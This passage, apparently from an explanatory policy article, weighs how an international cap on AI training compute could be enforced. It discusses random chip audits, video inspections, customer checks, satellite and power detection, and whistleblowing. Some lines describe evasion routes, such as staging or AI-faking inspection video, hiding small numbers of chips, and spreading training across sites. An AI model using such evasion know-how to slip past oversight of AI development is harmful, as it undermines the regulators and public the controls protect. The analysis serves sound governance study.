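Catching bulk diversion takes far fewer random requests than enforcing a strict cap. Nvidia's count left 37 percent of Megaspeed's chips unaccounted for. If that many were missing, ten requests would have a 99 percent chance of revealing a gap. But if the operator of a data centre with 29,000 chips had sold only 290 of them, enough to break MIRI's cap, officials would need about 300 requests for a 95 percent chance of finding out.

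Video inspections cost less than in-person visits, but an operator could stage the scene or use AI to fake the live video. Auditors can make this harder by giving unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular server. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, so large-scale camera monitoring is practical where governments cooperate.

#### Customers, power and people

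Sellers can check a customer's ownership and business before a sale without the consent of the customer's government. Such a check stopped the alleged attempt to order 750 servers through Thailand, but checks did not prevent the sales in the Supermicro case. Sellers also can't learn from these checks what happens to the chips after the sale. Cloud companies can keep checking a customer, but they would have to share information to notice a training run split among several of them, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*.

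Satellites and power data work best for detecting large sites. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalent chips hard to hide and think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be difficult below 100. If they are right, outsiders would probably discover a project that used 29,000 chips in one place to reach 10²⁶ operations, but might miss one that used 290 to reach 10²⁴.

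Even a small project needs staff who could expose it. The report on DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors. If each of 200 employees independently had a hypothetical 1 percent chance of informing on their employer, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one would do so. Rahman counts whistleblowing among the most effective countermeasures, and MIRI's draft would offer asylum to anyone who exposed a banned project. Whistleblowing would work less well against a small, loyal team or in a country that closely watches its scientists and their families.

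### Is AI easier to police than oil?

Scher and colleagues think a coalition could enforce the limits they propose if it acted soon, because AI chips are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. Their case is strong for chips not yet made but weaker for the millions already in use, which coalition members would have to find and register. The draft gives them 120 days to do so, and some governments and companies would have reasons to hide a few hundred chips.

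Sceptics argue that a limit on AI would be hard to enforce because evading it could be so valuable. Russia pays several times the normal price for Chinese electronics, and a government that expected a banned AI model to give it a decisive advantage might pay far more. It might also need only one willing supplier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) regards distributed training as the strongest argument for the sceptics' view, and warns that if the method keeps improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

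The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their arguments apply to different caps and different years. A coalition that included China and the main chip-making countries could probably prevent most runs of 10²⁶ operations today, because such runs need tens of thousands of chips or a very costly distributed network. None of the methods above seems able to catch every run of 10²⁴. But if the computation needed for a given performance keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a cap of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over four years to keep out the same models.
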